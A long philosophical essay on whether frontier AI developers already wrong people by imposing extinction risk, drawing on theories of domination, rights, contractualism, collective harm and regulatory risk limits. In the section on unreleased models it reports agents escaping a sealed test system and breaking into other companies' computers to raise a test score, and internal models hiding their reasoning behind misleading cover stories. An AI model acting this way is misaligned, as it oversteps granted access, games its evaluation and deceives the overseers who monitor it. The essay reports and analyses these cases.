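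Maheshwari and Nyholm say that a risk is dominating when the person who bears it has less power than the person who imposes it, depends on him, and has no control over how he uses his power. Equals can also dominate each other, like two drunk drivers on the same road. Their main example comes from Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars in 2018. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Companies had moved their experiments to Arizona from states with stricter safety rules, such as California, and no law required them to consult nearby residents.

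Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) extend the idea to AI in general. They ask who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who bears it. The passenger in a self-driving taxi depends on the developer, but she chose to ride and the developer is accountable to her. A pedestrian made no such choice and can do little except campaign for a ban, so on their view the developer dominates her.

The farmer is in the pedestrian's position, with even less chance of escape. This matters because Maheshwari and Nyholm judge dependency partly by how hard it would be to leave. A swimmer who distrusts his coach can find another, and a resident of Chandler could have moved to a different town, but the farmer has nowhere safe to go. Douglas and colleagues worry about moral hazard, which arises when the person who decides and benefits does not bear the risk. The leaders of AI companies, however, would die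 in an extinction along with everyone else. This gives them a motive for caution, as it does the taxi driver at the bridge, but the farmer still has no more control than the driver's passengers had.

Maheshwari and Nyholm's account implies that developers already wrong the people they put at risk, largely regardless of the size of the risk. A 1% chance of harm would leave those people at the developers' mercy just as a 10% chance would. A company that voluntarily stopped work would still dominate them as long as it could restart whenever it liked.

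But developers' power was subject to more checks by the end of 2026 than it had been a year earlier. An American executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic was not acting with impunity, since the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

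It is less clear how much this helps the farmer. The framework concerned the release of models, but a company can train a model and use it internally without releasing it. Douglas and colleagues also follow the political theorist Frank Lovett, who treats power as arbitrary unless effective rules constrain it and everyone concerned knows the rules. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Maheshwari and Nyholm rely mostly on the theory of Philip Pettit, whose test is whether the people subject to a power control it. American voters have a little control over the Commerce Department, but the farmer has none. The interventions gave a foreign government some of the power over her that only companies had held before. Maheshwari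 and Nyholm allow that domination comes in degrees, and hers has changed only slightly.

Critics say the account condemns too much. People who throw a frisbee in a park or drive to work also expose others to small risks at their own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that such domination counts against these activities but that their benefits often outweigh it. Elsewhere, however, they write that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. If benefits can excuse domination on the roads, a developer will say benefits can excuse it in AI too, and the account needs a further principle to explain why not. The account also implies that the leader of every nuclear-armed state dominates the farmer, although many people would accept that. It has the same trouble with infants as Oberdiek's account, because Pettit's theory concerns relations between adults. Maheshwari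 and Nyholm concede that risk may wrong small children for some other reason.

### A right against high risk

Other philosophers start from rights. If the farmer has a right that others not put her in danger, developers can violate it without harming her, restricting her choices or dominating her. But it is hard to define this right without forbidding almost everything, a difficulty known as the paralysis problem. Someone who makes toast, for example, creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills the neighbours. If every neighbour had a right against that chance, nobody would be allowed to make toast.

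Judith Thomson, who did much to start the modern debate on risk, considered limiting the right against risk to high risks. According to Bowen, she ultimately did not think that people have rights against risk, though she saw the appeal. AI development would clearly violate the limited right if the danger is as great as Turner or Hubinger estimates. One round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17% risk of death. Turner's estimate of one in three is equivalent to two bullets in six chambers, and Hubinger's estimate of 10% to one bullet in ten. A right against high risk would seem to be of little use if it permitted a 10% chance of death. The farmer and her youngest child would have this right whether or not they knew about the danger.

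But the roulette player takes her risk in one second, while the developers' 10% builds up over ten years, across several companies and many releases, and no single release need come close to the threshold. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm argues that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk without an adequate account of where the threshold lies. For AI, such an account would have to specify which risks to add together as well as how high to set the threshold.

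David McCarthy instead keeps the right against all risks but denies that it is absolute. On his view, the person making toast infringes her neighbours' rights but has a good enough reason to do so. Handfield and Pisciotta describe his position as a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* On this view, a developer who estimated the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand would still infringe the farmer's right. Whether the developer also wronged her would depend on its justification, so McCarthy's view makes premise 3 easier to defend but makes the argument depend more on premise 4. Holm doubts that the approach is practical, because everyone would owe compensation to almost everyone else for the risks of ordinary life.

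The weight of such a right is also puzzling. As Bowen notes, many theories hold that a right's weight depends on how much its violation would harm the holder, which is why a right against torture weighs more than a right against a slap. A round of Russian roulette does no harm if the gun doesn't fire, yet the sleeper's right against it seems very weighty. One could instead weigh the right by the harm risked, which for the farmer is death.

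Smith suggests that the trouble lies in thinking of risk only as probability. He distinguishes how probable a bad outcome is from how normal it would be, which depends on whether it would call for a special explanation. If a toaster burns the house down, people look for a faulty wire. A loaded gun going off during Russian roulette needs no such explanation, even if the gun has a thousand chambers and is far less likely to fire.

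This idea is useful for AI because it does not require a precise estimate. If Christiano is right about superintelligence built without more robust alignment, losing control of it would be normal and need no special explanation. That would change if developers had well-tested safeguards that could fail only through a freak combination of faults. But if Hubinger is right that the deadly risk does not come from present models, Smith's approach makes the right easier to apply to a future decision to build superintelligence than to the release of today's models.

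### Whether sincere safety work answers the complaint

In a 2009 essay that Maheshwari and Nyholm quote, Rahul Kumar considers a drunk driver who comes close to you but hits nobody. Kumar, a contractualist, thinks the driver has wronged you simply because he has, without justification, "taken your life in his hands". You are entitled to expect other drivers to keep the risk to you within acceptable limits, and he has failed to do so, deliberately or through negligence. He has not given your life its due weight when deciding how to act.

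Unlike the drunk driver, frontier developers can reply that they think about the danger constantly. They employ researchers to study it, and they test their models before release, so they can't fairly be accused of giving no thought to other people's lives, as the roulette player can.

On Kumar's account, however, it matters whether precautions bring a risk within acceptable limits, and sincere concern does not make up for failing to do so. A drunk driver who is anxious about pedestrians might drive home at half speed, watching the pavement. His precautions reduce the risk, but he is still drunk, and pedestrians are entitled to expect him not to drive at all. Anthropic as Hubinger describes it, trying its best but still without a plan, is uncomfortably similar to this driver. A developer with good evidence that its safeguards had cut the chance of extinction to one in ten million would have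 a much better answer to the farmer.

Safety work can still affect what complaint she has. A company that did none would fail her in a further way, by ignoring a danger it could have reduced. A company that lets a bad test result stop a release gives her life some weight against its own interests, while one that limits researchers to improvements that fit the release schedule gives her life weight only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

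Kumar's account also applies to people who, like LeCun, do not believe in the danger. Kumar counts negligent failures as wrongs, so if the evidence for the danger is good enough, a developer who dismissed it could wrong the farmer as much as one who worried about it.

The weak point is the phrase "acceptable limits". People on the road know roughly what to expect of one another from law and long practice, but there is no established practice for building superintelligence. Bowen criticises the related view that imposing a risk harms people by disrespecting them. He says imposing a risk is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to impose it, so the disrespect cannot explain the duty. One can raise a similar objection to Kumar, since the farmer's expectation of safety is legitimate only if she already has a claim to it.

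A contractualist can reply that the limits come from asking which principles each person could reasonably reject. The farmer could point to her chance of dying, and a patient in Accra could point to the treatment he might lose if development stopped. The verdict then depends on how we compare their complaints, especially on whether we judge them ex ante or ex post. Kumar explains well why sincerity is not enough, but his account does not by itself show that a 10% risk is too high.

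### The view that only actual harm counts

Some people reject all of these explanations and hold that one person wrongs another only by making her worse off. The risk of extinction has not yet made the farmer's life worse, so on this view nobody has yet wronged her by imposing it. The developers may still be acting recklessly, and other people may have complaints about harms that AI has already done.

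American injury law mostly doesn't hold people liable for risk alone. Judge Frank Easterbrook summed up the traditional rule as "No injury, no tort." In 2010 and 2011 Toyota faced hundreds of lawsuits over cars that allegedly accelerated suddenly. Scheuerman (2013) notes in *Against Liability for Private Risk Exposure* that many of the owners who sued had never experienced the problem and did not claim to have suffered distress. Scheuerman argues that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests, and that neither utilitarian reasoning nor justice supports making people pay for imposing it.

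The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky give a reason for the rule in *Unrealized Torts*. The duties of negligence law, they argue, are duties to take care not to injure people, and not duties to avoid creating risks. They would allow some claims for fear of future injury, but only where the fear comes from exposure to an objective threat. That would exclude the farmer, who isn't afraid. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, document how widely courts and scholars accept the harm requirement, and challenge it. (This is Ronen Perry, not Stephen.)

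The law is only modest evidence about morality here, because courts have practical reasons to turn such claims away, such as being unable to hear a case about every near miss on the roads. Criminal law also treats risk differently. The Model Penal Code makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death, even if nobody gets hurt. Defenders of the harm-only view can accept this, since the state may punish dangerous conduct to protect the public without supposing that it wronged anyone in particular. They could defend strict regulation of AI on the same grounds.

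Their view is less convincing about the sleeping housemate. It implies that if she woke just as the trigger clicked, she could complain only of the fright, and if she slept on, of nothing at all. Extinction makes the difficulty worse. Anyone hurt by an ordinary danger can still complain afterwards. Extinction would leave no one to complain, so on this view a company could gamble with every life on Earth without ever facing a living person entitled to object on her own behalf.

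### What each account requires

The table assumes that developers' current work raises the farmer's chance of dying and that they have no adequate justification for it. "Yes" in the last column means that a 10% risk would be enough if the evidence supported that figure.

| Account | What must be true for a present wrong | Would a stated 10% suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse prospects | Being at risk is itself a harm, and the person does not want the gamble | Yes, for most people |
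| Fewer safe options | The risk removes options that she would otherwise have now | Doubtful, because the danger is the same whatever she chooses |
| Unchecked power | Developers can put her in danger at will, and she has no control over them or over anyone who could stop them | Yes, and a much smaller chance would do, but not if she had real control |
| Right against high risk | The risk is above the threshold when counted over the right period and for the right agent | Yes for the decade as a whole, perhaps not for one release |
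| Due weight | The risk exceeds what she could reasonably be asked to accept, despite the developers' precautions | Probably, depending on what others would lose if development stopped |
| Only harm that occurs | The risk has already left her worse off | No |

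## Whether present work already imposes the risk, and who imposes it

Hubinger's estimate, like most estimates from developers and their staff, concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A developer could therefore tell the farmer in Ghana that it has only been working towards something dangerous and can still stop. If that defence failed, it could argue that its rivals would build the same systems without it.

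### A bomb that its maker may yet dismantle

Suppose a man is building a bomb in his flat in a tower block. He has not decided what to do with it and may take it apart. It is unclear whether he has already put his neighbours at risk or has only prepared to.

Building the bomb is arguably preparation, because the builder must still decide whether to set it off. If it can't go off without that decision, and he dismantles it instead, it never endangered anyone. Criminal law similarly distinguishes preparing a crime from attempting it, although most countries also make building a bomb at home a crime in itself.

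His freedom to dismantle the bomb would not reassure his neighbours, because they can't infer from it how likely he is to set the bomb off. If the evidence suggests a 10% chance that he will, each of them is already worse off ex ante. The man can't treat his choice as a matter of chance in the same way, since it is up to him. But he has evidence about his own character, including how often he has given up projects after working on them for years. On an evidence-relative standard, his ability to stop counts in his favour only to the extent that he has reason to expect to use it.

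Even a man with strong resolve can't rely on this defence if the bomb might go off while he is building it, if he couldn't tell when it had become too dangerous to keep, or if other people had copied it. All three problems have counterparts in AI development.

### Models that nobody outside has used

Accidents have already happened during AI development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a sealed test system onto the internet and broken into the computers of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The break-ins happened before any decision to release the agents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that nobody was hurt and that the financial damage was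 minimal, but argues that more capable agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

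Mills's sources are anonymous, but the companies' replies do not contradict them. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training. If so, a developer can't argue that it imposes no risk until it releases a model.

AI developers also use models they have not released. In August, Anthropic described an exploratory model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Anthropic's staff were using the model "heavily" to write code, generate data and carry out long tasks autonomously, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

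None of this shows that the models of 2026 could kill everyone. According to Mills, they had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, and the ability to break into a software company falls far short of the ability to cause human extinction. Accidents with today's models probably account for only a small part of Hubinger's 10%.

A larger part of the risk may come from developers' difficulty in telling when to stop. A developer's promise to stop at the danger point gives little assurance if the developer may be unable to recognize that point. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. He thinks that this process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Researchers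 have checked models by reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story". One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Developers have shown they can pause their work. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its work on a model called Astra after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the same week that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its safeguards. But delaying a model is much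 easier than abandoning it, and OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra.

Abandoning the work would be extremely expensive. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power, and interprets its prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A developer under these pressures may sincerely intend to stop if its work proves too dangerous, but the public would be wise to doubt that it will.

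### Effects that stopping cannot undo

Developers also raise the risk by prompting or helping others to build frontier AI, and no later decision of their own can undo this. If the bomb-maker's work has prompted his neighbours to build bombs too, or if he has pinned his diagrams to the noticeboard, dismantling his own bomb does not make the building safe.

Amodei accepts that developers spur one another on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a leading company has more power to pull the rest towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". How much this matters depends on how far a lost year would have reduced the risk. In his earlier essay, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. By the same reasoning, a company that spurs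 its rivals to reach those levels a year or two sooner greatly increases the risk. Amodei could answer that extra time would have helped less in the past, since he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that would excuse only the early years of the race.

Methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change employers, and when companies train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Some disclosures may reduce the risk. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, so that developers could compare their progress and agree on safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

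Suppose, for illustration, that the present course carries a 10% chance of extinction, and that a 1% chance would remain if every developer stopped tomorrow, because other people could use the methods they left behind. Developers' past work has then created one percentage point of risk that stopping can't remove, and the other nine depend on what they do next.

Whether the farmer can complain today about those nine points depends on what makes risk wrongful. If worsening people's prospects wrongs them, she can, because an estimate like Hubinger's already allows for the chance that developers will stop in time. If she has a right only against acts that have already endangered her, she can complain only of the one point and whatever risk current experiments add. On the view that unchecked power wrongs people, the bomb-maker wrongs his neighbours as soon as he has a working bomb, whatever he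 decides to do with it. But developers do not yet have the equivalent of that bomb, so even on this view their present power over the farmer is partly the power to build it.

### If others would build it anyway

The other defence appeals to marginal risk, the difference one developer's conduct makes to the total risk, given what the others do. Suppose five companies build frontier AI and together create a 10% chance that everyone dies. If one stops and the other four continue, the chance falls to 9.5%, so that company's marginal risk is half a percentage point. For eight billion people, that is 40 million expected deaths (0.005 × 8 billion), although in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. If the total risk were divided equally among the five companies, each one's share would be two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths.

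The company will prefer the smaller figure, but half a percentage point still gives the farmer a 1 in 200 chance of death, half the chance that the passengers face in Häggström's taxi example. To clear itself, the company would have to show that its marginal risk is close to zero or negative, not just that it is a small part of the total.

The companies' marginal risks also leave out most of the danger. If each of the five companies would lower the risk by half a percentage point by stopping alone, their marginal risks add up to 2.5 points, or 200 million of the 800 million expected deaths. If all five stopped together, the whole ten points would disappear, leaving aside what others could do with their methods. The 7.5-point difference exists because if one company stopped alone, its rivals would make up for most of what it stopped doing.

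Early in 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute over a refusal the company had made on safety grounds. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). This is good evidence that one developer can quickly replace another as a supplier, but weaker evidence about research, because a company can sell an existing model within hours, while replacing a rival's discoveries might take months or years.

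Safety-minded developers go further and say that the risk would rise if they left. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders thought they could make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. If he is right, Anthropic's marginal contribution to the risk is negative.

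| Total risk if one company stops | Its marginal risk | What its staying does to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | +0.5 points | Adds 40 million |
| 10% | 0 | Nothing |
| 10.5% | −0.5 points | Prevents 40 million |

Amodei is judging his own company, and nobody can observe a world in which it never existed. His claim also conflates the company's overall effect since its founding with the effect of staying in the race now. A company that sped up the race for five years might now do more good than harm by staying, because the earlier harm has already happened and its safety work continues. That would be a reason to stay, but it would not excuse the earlier harm.

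Each of the five companies could truthfully say that it lowers the risk, even if the five together were responsible for all of it. Suppose the risk is 10% with all five companies, 10.5% with any four of them, and zero with none. This could happen if each company did safety research that the others copied, so that losing any one would make the rest more dangerous.

### Harm that several people do together

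In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. On the usual definition of harm, neither of them harms him, since he would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. By the same reasoning, if five companies together give the farmer a 10% chance of death, each may be wronging her even if its leaving would not lower that chance.

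But Parfit also rejects the idea that each person is responsible for an equal share of what the group does. In one of his examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Suppose three people are already on the platform, a fourth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere on his own, and a fifth is ready to take the fourth's place. If the fourth credits himself with a quarter of the hundred lives, he will join the three and the ten will die, even though the miners would have been saved without him. A company deciding whether to leave should likewise consider the 40 million expected deaths that its leaving would prevent, not its notional share of 160 million. The 160 million figure might matter later, when dividing the cost of repair.

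Parfit needs a test for who belongs to the group, because otherwise any passer-by could be added to the two gunmen. His test picks out the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. For the murdered man, that is the two gunmen. For AI, it would include the five developers and leave out a firm that merely sells an app built on their models. But if one chipmaker could have stopped all five by refusing to supply them, the smallest group would be the chipmaker alone, and the people who trained the models would not be responsible. That is hard to accept, so the test can't be a complete account of responsibility for AI.

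Courts have faced the same problem. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, a fire started by a railway's locomotive merged with another fire and burned a man's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, even though nobody knew who had started the other fire. If each fire-setter could avoid liability by blaming the other, the owner would have no claim against anyone.

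A developer may claim that its work makes people safer, which was not true of the gunmen or the railway. Another of Parfit's examples fits that claim better. One person has tricked a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person does nothing wrong, since his act saves a life and leaves the dying man no worse off. A company is in a similar position if it enters a race it did not start and can't stop, and makes everyone safer by entering. A company that helped to start the race, or keeps making it faster, is more like the poisoner because it has helped to create the danger.

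### How developers have used the argument

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

In June Anthropic replaced them with a conditional offer. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development (Quartz, 2026). They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. They thought a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced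 laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. According to a summary by Fudan University, their reason for not going first was that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

The same reasoning appeared on 28 July 2026 in "Pacing the Frontier", the industry's best-known collective appeal. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki were among them. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government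 to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

The letter makes it harder for the signatories' employers to deny that slowing down could be necessary, although the signatories neither asked for a slowdown itself nor promised one. It also presents "others would build it anyway" as a problem that somebody should solve rather than an excuse.

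Amodei's September essay followed the same pattern. He proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside each company, coordinating the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and made the other two depend on others. In November he described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a much weaker promise than stopping until somebody knows how to build it safely. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but the company could still believe that alignment is possible.

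### Joining a company that should not have this power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. Speaking for himself, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also doesn't think benefits such as new medicines currently justify the danger. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it otherwise.

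Carlsmith took the job because he thought it might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, since he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without the company. But his decision did not depend on that judgement, because he thinks a person's work can make the world better, and taking the job can be right, even at a company that makes the world worse overall.

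These views are consistent. Residents of the tower block can hold that nobody should be allowed to keep a bomb there and still be glad when an engineer moves in with the bomb-maker to fit a safety catch. The engineer lowers the risk but may also make the bomb-maker look more responsible than he is. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger and accepts that a salary and shares in the company could distort his judgement.

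Carlsmith's position justifies less than it may appear to. The engineer's reason for moving in does not give the bomb-maker a reason to carry on. A researcher who makes models safer can give the farmer a better justification than one who makes them more capable, and neither justification automatically extends to their employer. Carlsmith thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic to do what it is doing. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone in the world as it is, but he thinks a time may come when it should leave the race even if no one else does.

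### Offering to stop if others stop

The situation Anthropic describes is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma it is often compared to. In an assurance game, a company would stop if it could verify that its rivals had stopped, and the obstacle is mistrust. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would carry on even if it knew that its rivals had stopped, because each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped.

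This makes the excuse weaker, because developers can do something about mistrust. They can open their computing centres to inspectors, pay for research on verification, and say exactly what they would accept as proof. Carlsmith doubts that every company is in this position, since some said they were determined to race ahead regardless. A company's offer to stop along with everyone else means little if the company knows that one rival will never accept.

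Five bomb-makers in the tower block might each say that he will dismantle his bomb when the other four do. The residents can reasonably reply that all five could do it tonight, so their complaint against the group is just as strong. Their complaint against each man depends on what he has done to persuade the others, and on whether he is still making his own bomb bigger while he waits. By that standard, Anthropic and OpenAI have done something, since both endorsed the employees' request, Anthropic let in evaluators, and OpenAI published its measurements. But both have also continued to train more powerful models.

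A company's offer to stop if others do doesn't make the farmer any safer if nobody has accepted it. The offer may show that the company gives her life some weight, and it may mean that stopping alone would do no good. But it can't replace stopping, and the more the company profits from the delay, the more it needs to show that it is trying to end that delay.

### What governments owe

Governments could remove the developers' best excuse by requiring them all to slow down together. Companies may not be able to arrange this on their own, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A government that neither limits the pace of development nor lets companies agree to limit it helps the danger persist.

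By the autumn of 2026 each side was asking the other to act. The July signatories had appealed to Washington. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the developers to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight later that month. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China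 for reporting incidents.

Some developers had asked for more than this. In June Amodei called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. That is a good reason for governments to write the rules themselves, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, and a developer's warning can be true even when it serves the developer's interests.

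A government that merely fails to stop a bomb-maker has done less wrong than the bomb-maker, at least if it did not know what he was building. The US government knows what AI developers are building, and it has also encouraged them and bought their products, so it can't present itself as a bystander. It owes its citizens protection from a danger that they can't escape individually. Its duty to a farmer in Ghana is less settled. Under international law, a state must not let people use its territory to do serious damage in another state. An arbitration tribunal applied this principle in 1941 to fumes drifting from a Canadian smelter into Washington State, but it required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody can supply for a catastrophe that has not happened. Ghana's government owes the farmer protection more directly, but it has no frontier developer to regulate and can only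 press the governments that do.

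## The reply that each person's risk is small

A woman who drives to work exposes every pedestrian on her route to a small risk of death without asking them. Airlines and chemical plants do the same to people who live under flight paths or near the plants. Hardly anyone thinks that a careful driver wrongs each person she passes. Forbidding all such risks would bring back the paralysis problem, since it would rule out driving, flying and most industry. A frontier developer can argue that it is like the careful driver, because it does useful work, takes precautions and exposes each person to a small risk of death.

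People also gain from the activities that put them at risk. Each person in Britain has roughly a one in a million chance of being killed by electricity each year, according to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy statement by the country's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. But electricity saves many more lives than it takes, by heating homes and running life-support machines. Someone who avoided all such risks would probably die sooner.

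The reply depends on two claims: that small risks of this kind wrong nobody, and that the risk from AI is one of them.

### Why everyday risks can be fair

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when other considerations override that right. He argues that it isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks. A factory might enrich the country as a whole while people living nearby bore all the health risks and received little of the money. But requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict. Drivers put strangers at risk without benefiting them, so under that rule anyone could forbid others to drive.

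Hansson avoids this problem by considering exchanges of risk. If everyone may drive, each person accepts some danger from other drivers in return for being allowed to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. One village might live beside a factory whose products it never uses, while using goods from a factory that endangers another village. Such exchanges can still be unfair, as when one class does all the dangerous work and lives barely better than it would outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

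This explains why careful drivers don't wrong the farmer in Ghana even if she has no car, since she benefits from the lorries that bring her fertiliser. AI developers, however, expose her to a chance of death, while she exposes them to nothing comparable. A developer could answer that the relevant system is technological progress as a whole, which has already brought her vaccines. But she could have had the vaccines without a race to superintelligence, so they don't compensate her for its dangers. The developer has to point to benefits from AI itself, and the larger the risk, the larger those benefits must be.

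### The stated risk beside a regulator's limits

HSE's tolerability limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. It treats a risk above that as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. It calls a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. Between the two, it expects whoever creates the risk to assess it properly and keep it as low as is reasonably practicable.

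Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% over ten years averages out at about 1.05% a year.

| Yearly risk of death | Level | 1.05% is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,500 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 105 |
| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Death from any cause, averaged over a lifetime | About 1 in 100 | About 1 |

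On these figures, AI would be about as dangerous to an average person as all other causes of death combined. It would be like a taxi driver jumping Häggström's bridge once a year with everyone in the world as a passenger. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly 1 person in 6,700. That is already above HSE's limit for the public, and the stated risk from AI is about seventy times higher than the risk from road accidents.

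HSE wrote its limits for Britain and describes them as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Another country might reasonably accept more danger in exchange for faster growth. But HSE also says that its limits rarely constrain British industries, because the risks in most of them are well below the limits. In 1999/2000 the death rate among workers in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, was about 1 in 14,600. Even if a regulator raised the limit for the public tenfold, the stated risk would still be more than ten times the new limit.

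Dividing the risk among companies doesn't make it small either. In the earlier example of five companies, each added only half a percentage point to a total of 10%, given what the others did. Over ten years that is about 0.05% a year, five times HSE's limit for the public. To fall within the limit, the chance of extinction over the decade would have to be at most about 0.1%, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure. Altman may believe the chance is that small, since he called the odds "very low". But a developer that accepts anything like Hubinger's figure can't defend itself by saying that the risk is small.

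The absence of a disaster so far also doesn't show that the risk is small. At 1.05% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster over any five years would be about 95%, so five safe years would be little evidence against that rate. Hansson makes a related point about toxic chemicals. Studies of human populations can reliably detect only increases in disease of about a tenth or more. A substance that kills 1 person in 100 through a common illness can therefore go undetected, even though the usual proposals for a negligible risk are far lower, at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

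### One in a million

The reply is stronger if a developer has good grounds for estimating the risk from a new model at 1 in a million. If all developers together released one such model a year, the yearly risk would equal HSE's broadly acceptable level.

Häggström points out that the expected death toll would still be large:

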